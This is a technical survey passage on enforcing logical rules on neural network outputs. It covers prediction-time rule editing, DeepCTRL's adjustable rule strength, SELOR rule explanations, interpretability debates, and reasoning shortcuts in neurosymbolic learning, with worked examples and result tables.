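Rules that apply at prediction time give the user the most control, because the user can add, remove or reweight a rule and the change affects the next prediction. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for cases where the training data no longer match current policy. Users edit rules applied on top of the model's predictions, without retraining the model. For example, a bank that raises its minimum age for a loan from 18 to 21 could apply the new limit the same day.

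The effect of a rule can depend on which other rules are active. The table shows four settings for the shark photograph. In each, the answer is the most probable output that the rules permit.

| Active rules | Permitted outputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | shark but not fish |
| "shark implies fish" | all except "shark but not fish" | shark and fish |
| "shark implies fish" and "no fish in this folder" | neither | neither |
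| "no fish in this folder" | shark but not fish, neither | shark but not fish |

In the third row, a rule about fish has removed the shark label. A user can predict this when there are only two rules, but with the 243 driving rules in ROAD-R, they would probably have to rerun a set of test videos after each rule change to see what else it affected.

The user can also check compliance without the model's weights by applying the rule to each output and counting violations. If 1,000 photographs produce no violations, the violation rate for photographs from the same source is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

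### Setting a rule's strength after training

Training usually fixes the strength of a rule. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, present a method called DeepCTRL that lets the user choose the strength at prediction time. It has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. One encoder learns mainly from the labelled data and the other mainly from the rule. Each training step works as follows:

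1. Draw a random rule strength α between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the rule encoder's numbers by α and the data encoder's numbers by 1 − α, and join the two lists.
3. Pass the joined list to a final network, which makes the prediction.
4. Adjust all three networks to lower α × (rule loss) + ρ × (1 − α) × (prediction loss).

The constant ρ is the rule loss divided by the prediction loss before training starts, which puts the two terms on the same scale. For the shark photograph, the rule loss could be P(shark) − P(fish) = 0.3. If the correct answer is "shark and fish", the log loss is −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27, so ρ is about 0.24.

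Because the network is trained with many values of α, the user can later choose any of them. Seo and colleagues draw α from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which favours the extremes. About 81% of its values are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution. This trains the two encoders to do different jobs, and it worked better in their tests than drawing α uniformly.

Some rules, such as "a higher price does not increase sales", compare two inputs. The method enforces the price rule by raising the price slightly, running the network again and penalising any increase in predicted sales.

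The first test was to predict the next position and speed of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). Friction drains energy from the pendulum, so the rule was that its energy must not rise. At every setting of α, DeepCTRL predicted more accurately and obeyed the rule more often than a network trained without the rule.

Seo and colleagues then looked for a value of α that would satisfy the rule in more than 90% of predictions. On the validation data, which they used to choose the setting, α had to be above 0.6. On new test data, the same setting satisfied the rule in only 80.2% of predictions. A network with a fixed penalty, chosen in the same way, reached 71.6%. The user can therefore raise or lower the compliance rate, but cannot set it exactly.

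The second test predicted weekly shop sales using a rule that only sometimes holds, that a higher price does not increase sales. DeepCTRL beat the ordinary network on items whose sales clearly fell when prices rose, but the ordinary network did slightly better when Seo and colleagues included items with a weaker link between price and sales. The best value of α was higher when this link was stronger.

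They also trained both networks on items with a moderate link between price and sales, then applied them to the wider group. The ordinary network's average error was 0.050. DeepCTRL's was 0.045 at its best α, which fell from 0.45 to 0.3. For items whose sales tended to rise with price, the best α was 0, so the rule did not help.

**Different groups of patients.** The third test used 70,000 patient records to predict heart disease, with the rule that higher blood pressure means higher risk. Many patients in the training group did not fit this pattern, and for that group any use of the rule increased the error. When Seo and colleagues applied the same network to a group that mostly fit the pattern, the error fell steadily as α rose to 1 and kept falling up to 1.4, beyond the range used in training.

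Choosing the most accurate α normally requires some labelled examples from the new group. The pendulum test suggests that α could instead be chosen by measuring how many predictions obey the rule, which requires no labels. On the validation data, the error was lowest when about 60% of predictions obeyed the rule. On the test data, the α that gave 60% compliance also gave the lowest error.

Developers of language models have a similar control, which sets how strongly they change the model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that they usually set it by trial and error, and that the model performs worse when the setting is too strong. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests small add-ons whose strength a provider could raise during a suspicious conversation, though this also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

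### When the rule is in the weights

Most training methods do not keep this control. A network may have learned a rule from a penalty, a multiplier, a corrected teacher or, in an output-constrained Bayesian network, a prior over its weights, but the rule's influence is mixed with everything else the network learned. Seo and colleagues point out that the weight of a fixed penalty has to be set before training, and that training with multipliers has to start again for each new setting.

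A developer can still enforce further rules on the outputs of such a network, but cannot remove the old one without retraining it. Suppose the bank had trained its network with a penalty for lending to anyone under 21, and then lowered the limit to 18. The network would still tend to reject 19-year-olds until the bank retrained it. If the limit were in a separate rule, the bank would only have to change 21 to 18.

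DeepCTRL falls between these cases. The user can weaken the rule at any time, but changing to a different rule requires retraining because the rule encoder has learned only the original one. DeepCTRL also requires access to the training process, so someone who has only the outputs of a finished model cannot use it.

### What a readable rule tells the user

The case for interpretability is that a rule such as "every shark is a fish" is easy to understand, while a network's millions of weights are unreadable. If a layer guarantees the rule, the user knows that every prediction will satisfy it, and can test this more easily than a general description of how the network works. In their survey of logical constraints, Giunchiglia and colleagues expect writing such requirements to become a standard step in developing models, as it already is for other software.

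The size of the correction also shows how strongly the model's output conflicts with the rule. For the three photographs with violation probabilities of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02, a hard rule makes corrections of 0.545, 0.105 and 0.020, measured by KL divergence. A user with thousands of photographs could sort them by this number and look first at those with the largest conflicts. Krishna and colleagues used the same measure on "but" sentences to show that their network had barely learned the rule from distillation.

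When a projection enforces several rules, their Lagrange multipliers show which ones are changing the distribution. A rule whose multiplier is zero has no effect. DeepCTRL's rule strength, α, offers a similar clue, since the best α was higher for items that followed the pricing rule more closely. These numbers don't show whether the model or the rule is wrong. A large correction could mean that the model missed a fish or that it labelled a dolphin as a shark.

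### What the rule leaves unexplained

A rule about outputs does not explain why a model produced one permitted output rather than another. "Shark implies fish" permits three of the four combinations of the two labels, and the network's unexplained scores determine which of the three is output. ROAD-R has 41 yes-or-no labels. Its rules narrow the possible combinations as much as fixing about 19 labels would, leaving the equivalent of about 22 yes-or-no choices to the network.

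An enforced rule explains the corrections it makes. If a layer enforcing the rule "every shark is a fish" raises P(fish) from 0.4 to 0.7 because P(shark) is 0.7, the user can trace the "fish" label to the rule and the "shark" label. But the user doesn't know why the network predicted "shark". It may have detected fins, or it may have learned to associate large areas of blue water with sharks. The outputs would satisfy the rule in either case, so the user would discover that the network relied on the water only when it labelled a photograph of empty sea "shark" and "fish".

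Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* that constraints improve interpretability because they regulate a model's behaviour. This claim is reasonable if interpretability means being able to predict some of what a model will do, but much weaker if it means knowing why the model does it.

### A rule as the reason for each prediction

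Rules can also be used to supply the missing reasons for predictions. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) presents SELOR, a system that gives a rule linking input to output with every prediction. For a restaurant review, the rule might be that a text containing "amazing" and "relaxing" is positive. The system chooses a rule for each input instead of relying on rules written by people.

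SELOR replaces the last layer of a network with a generator that selects a few features of the input, such as words in a review. The final prediction depends only on those features. The system estimates how reliable the resulting rule is from the training data:

confidence = (matching examples with the predicted label + β) / (matching examples + K × β)

Here K is the number of possible labels, and β is a learned constant. With two labels and β = 1, a rule that matches 100 reviews, 90 of them positive, gets a confidence of 91/102 ≈ 0.89. A rule that matches only two reviews, both positive, gets 3/4 = 0.75, because two examples are weak evidence. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so a second network learns to estimate the counts.

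The explanations barely reduced accuracy. Across five combinations of dataset and network, SELOR's average area under the precision–recall curve was 77.97 out of 100, compared with 77.98 for the same networks without explanations.

Lee and colleagues then asked nine native English speakers to judge explanations for 50 reviews and 50 predictions about people's incomes. The table shows the percentage of explanations they considered reasonable grounds for the prediction. LIME and Anchor explain a finished model from the outside, while the other three methods build explanations into the model.

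| Method | Reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.8% | 42.7% |
| Anchor | 84.4% | 52.7% |
| SENN | 34.4% | 46.0% |
| RCN | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| SELOR | 94.4% | 90.7% |

The participants judged whether the reasons looked sensible, but did not have to predict what the model would do or find its mistakes. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues showed every explanation as a plain list of features, so the study did not test whether the logical form helped.

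SELOR also gives users some control. Its rules for positive reviews often contained the word "vegas", which seemed irrelevant, so Lee and colleagues removed it from the permitted features without retraining. This changed the explanations for 169 reviews. Some new explanations used more meaningful words, such as "tasteless", but others switched to "las". In at least one case a correct prediction became wrong, because the review contained no clearer sign of the writer's opinion.

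A rule that SELOR gives as a reason typically covers very few inputs ("awesome and tasty" applies to 0.37% of reviews), so a user would have to read a great many rules to understand the whole model. A neural network still selects which rule to give, and people cannot read how it makes that choice. Lee and colleagues also note that SELOR does not guarantee similar explanations for similar inputs.

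### Models that people can understand throughout

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should aim from the start for a model people can understand, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Its examples include small decision trees and scoring systems simple enough to memorise.

Their definition gives some support to the view that enforced rules make a model more interpretable. They call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints, chosen for its subject area, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand. The constraints they list include monotonicity, which covers rules such as "higher blood pressure never lowers the predicted risk". But they distinguish models whose full calculations people can follow from models whose predictions alone people can understand, and they often prefer the first. A black box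 with a rule on its outputs is at best in the second group.

COMPAS, the commercial system for predicting reoffending, can use more than 130 input variables, and typing errors in these have affected decisions about people's freedom. A rule on the outputs could equalise the rates at which COMPAS labels different groups as high-risk, as Yang and colleagues did with a network that imitated it, but the rule would not reveal a typing error in one defendant's file. Rudin and colleagues say that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a decision tree with only a couple of variables, where a clerk could spot such an error.

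They also dispute the analysis that led ProPublica to find bias in COMPAS. ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS that depended on race and, they argue, wrongly assumed that COMPAS itself depended on race in the same way. They see this as an example of how explaining a model from the outside can mislead.

Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, and that understanding a model helps developers find problems in the data. For tables of meaningful variables, most methods perform about equally well. They accept that neural networks have an advantage for photographs, where they recommend designs that show which stored examples a new image resembles. They consider interpretability unnecessary for low-stakes decisions, or where a person can check and correct each result.

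### What user studies have tested

No user study appears to have tested directly whether enforced output rules help people interpret or control a model. Such a study could give people the same model with and without the rules, then ask them to predict its outputs or find its mistakes. Seo and colleagues write that DeepCTRL improves trust, but their evidence shows only that its predictions obey the rules more often.

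Explanations can lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't. *How do I fool you?* (2019) showed 41 experts different explanations of the same black box. They found the actual model untrustworthy, but were very likely to trust it when the explanation left out race and gender. A true statement about a model's outputs could give similar false reassurance if users take it as a sign that the model is sound in other ways. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones.

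Giving people more control over a model does not necessarily change how much they trust or understand it. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compared experts who adjusted a model's training data by hand with others who used an automated tool. The experts who worked by hand produced better models, but the two groups reported similar trust and understanding.

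### Obeying a rule by denying its premise

Even perfect compliance can be misleading, because a network can satisfy "shark implies fish" by never predicting a shark.

The semantic loss pushes the shark score down as well as the fish score up, and the two pushes have the ratio:

(1 − P(shark)) : P(fish)

For the shark photograph, the ratio of the push against "shark" to the push toward "fish" is 0.3 to 0.4, so training pushes slightly harder toward "fish". But if the training data contain no "fish" labels and the network gives every photograph a P(fish) of 0.01, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.01. The push against "shark" is then 30 times as strong as the push toward "fish", and the network has little chance to learn what a fish looks like.

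Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes and instead gave the network the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 upside down. The last two columns of the table show how often the network satisfied the rule in each way, counting only images of sixes.

| Training | Accuracy on all digits | Upside-down image not labelled 9 | Image labelled 6 |
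|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2, another penalty | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The semantic loss raised compliance from 27.4% to 97.0% by making the network stop detecting nines in the upside-down images. The network did not learn to recognise sixes, and overall accuracy fell, but the training would have looked successful if only compliance had been measured.

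Li and colleagues address this by giving each part of the rule its own weight and learning these weights along with the network. For the shark photograph, "not a shark" has a loss of 0.7 and "fish" has a loss of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With equal weights, the rule's loss is 0.65, and training can then shift weight towards "fish", the part that is closer to being true. The learned weights also show how the network satisfies the rule, which helps modestly with interpretation.

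This remedy has not worked reliably. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment with several systems, training each for five passes through 10,000 examples. Li and colleagues' method recognised none of the sixes, perhaps because the training settings were different. Two systems did learn the digit. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7% of sixes, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3%. When they hid the nines instead, the two systems recognised 96.2% and 65.6% of nines. On a second collection of handwriting, they recognised only 56.6% and 42.4% of sixes.

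A developer can catch this problem by measuring how often the rule's premise is false and how often its conclusion is true, as well as how often the rule holds. If a penalty for breaking the shark rule improves compliance but the number of predicted sharks falls sharply, the network has probably learned to satisfy the rule by making its premise false.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also predict that both the premise and the conclusion are true but attach them to the wrong concepts, like the network that swapped the digits 1 and 2 but got their sum right. This is called a reasoning shortcut. It can also happen with the rules that sharks and trout are both fish, if the training labels show only whether each photograph contains a fish. A network that swaps "shark" and "trout" still predicts "fish" correctly and breaks neither rule.

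A rule that treats the two labels differently can expose the swap. Suppose every trout in the collection was in a river, none of the sharks were, and the labels record this. With the rule "trout implies river", the swapped network would have to predict a river for each shark, which the labels contradict.

Nothing about training a classifier directly on shark and trout labels would cause it to swap them, and enforcing a rule on the model after training cannot make it learn to do so.

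Where shortcuts do occur, they undermine both interpretability and control. In the driving example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, so the system would give a red light as its reason for stopping for a pedestrian. If a user then correctly changed the readable rule to let the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car would become dangerous. The network would label a pedestrian as a red light, the system would conclude that there were no pedestrians, and the car would drive on.

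*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, from April 2026, shows how to search for shortcuts before training. The method lists every assignment of labels to the network's internal outputs that satisfies the rules. If the intended assignment is the only one, no shortcut exists.

In the main example, a network has one output for each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules are that the labels for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the labels for 1 and 2. Each label must appear exactly once. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, written here as the labels given to 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order:

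0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120, 3210

Only the first is correct. If someone confirms that the output for 0 means 0, only 0123 and 0213 remain. Confirming the output for 1 then leaves only 0123, so two labels are enough to rule out all seven shortcuts.

Checking only for swaps between two labels would miss some shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but shifting all three can give (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1), and both satisfy the rules.

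The proposed repair finds a shortcut, fixes one output to its correct meaning and searches again. The table shows six of the eight tasks in the study. The search stopped after 10,000 assignments.

| Task | Internal outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each label appears once | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
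| Patterns of shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Scenes of objects (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The search took about half a second or less for every task, but the repair was practical only for the digits. For BDD-OIA, it had to fix all 21 outputs, which means telling the system what each one means. Fixing outputs at random worked in 80% of attempts on CLE4EVR, but neither approach worked on SDD-OIA within 100 rounds. The counts for the shapes, scenes and driving tasks come from a few artificial examples each, so a full training set would rule out some of these shortcuts. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general.

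Rules that leave no shortcuts do not guarantee that a network will learn the right meanings. Takemura and Inoue trained networks to recognise the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums leave two shortcuts, and adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes both. They then added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, which rule out nothing further. The table gives the percentage of digits each network recognised.

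| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

After the fifth sum, only the correct meanings satisfied the rules, but the network trained with the semantic loss still recognised fewer than one digit in five. The last two sums added no logical information, yet they raised the accuracy of Takemura and Inoue's method from 68.3% to 99.5%. Whether a network learns the correct meanings therefore depends on the training method and examples as well as the rules.

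The most direct remedy is to label the internal concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, but this is expensive. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that cheaper methods, such as training the network to reconstruct its input, work only in limited settings. It proposes networks built around prototypes, or typical examples of each concept, and shows that such networks have far fewer possible shortcuts if images of the same concept form clusters inside the network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* still describes preventing shortcuts effectively without costly labelling as an open problem.
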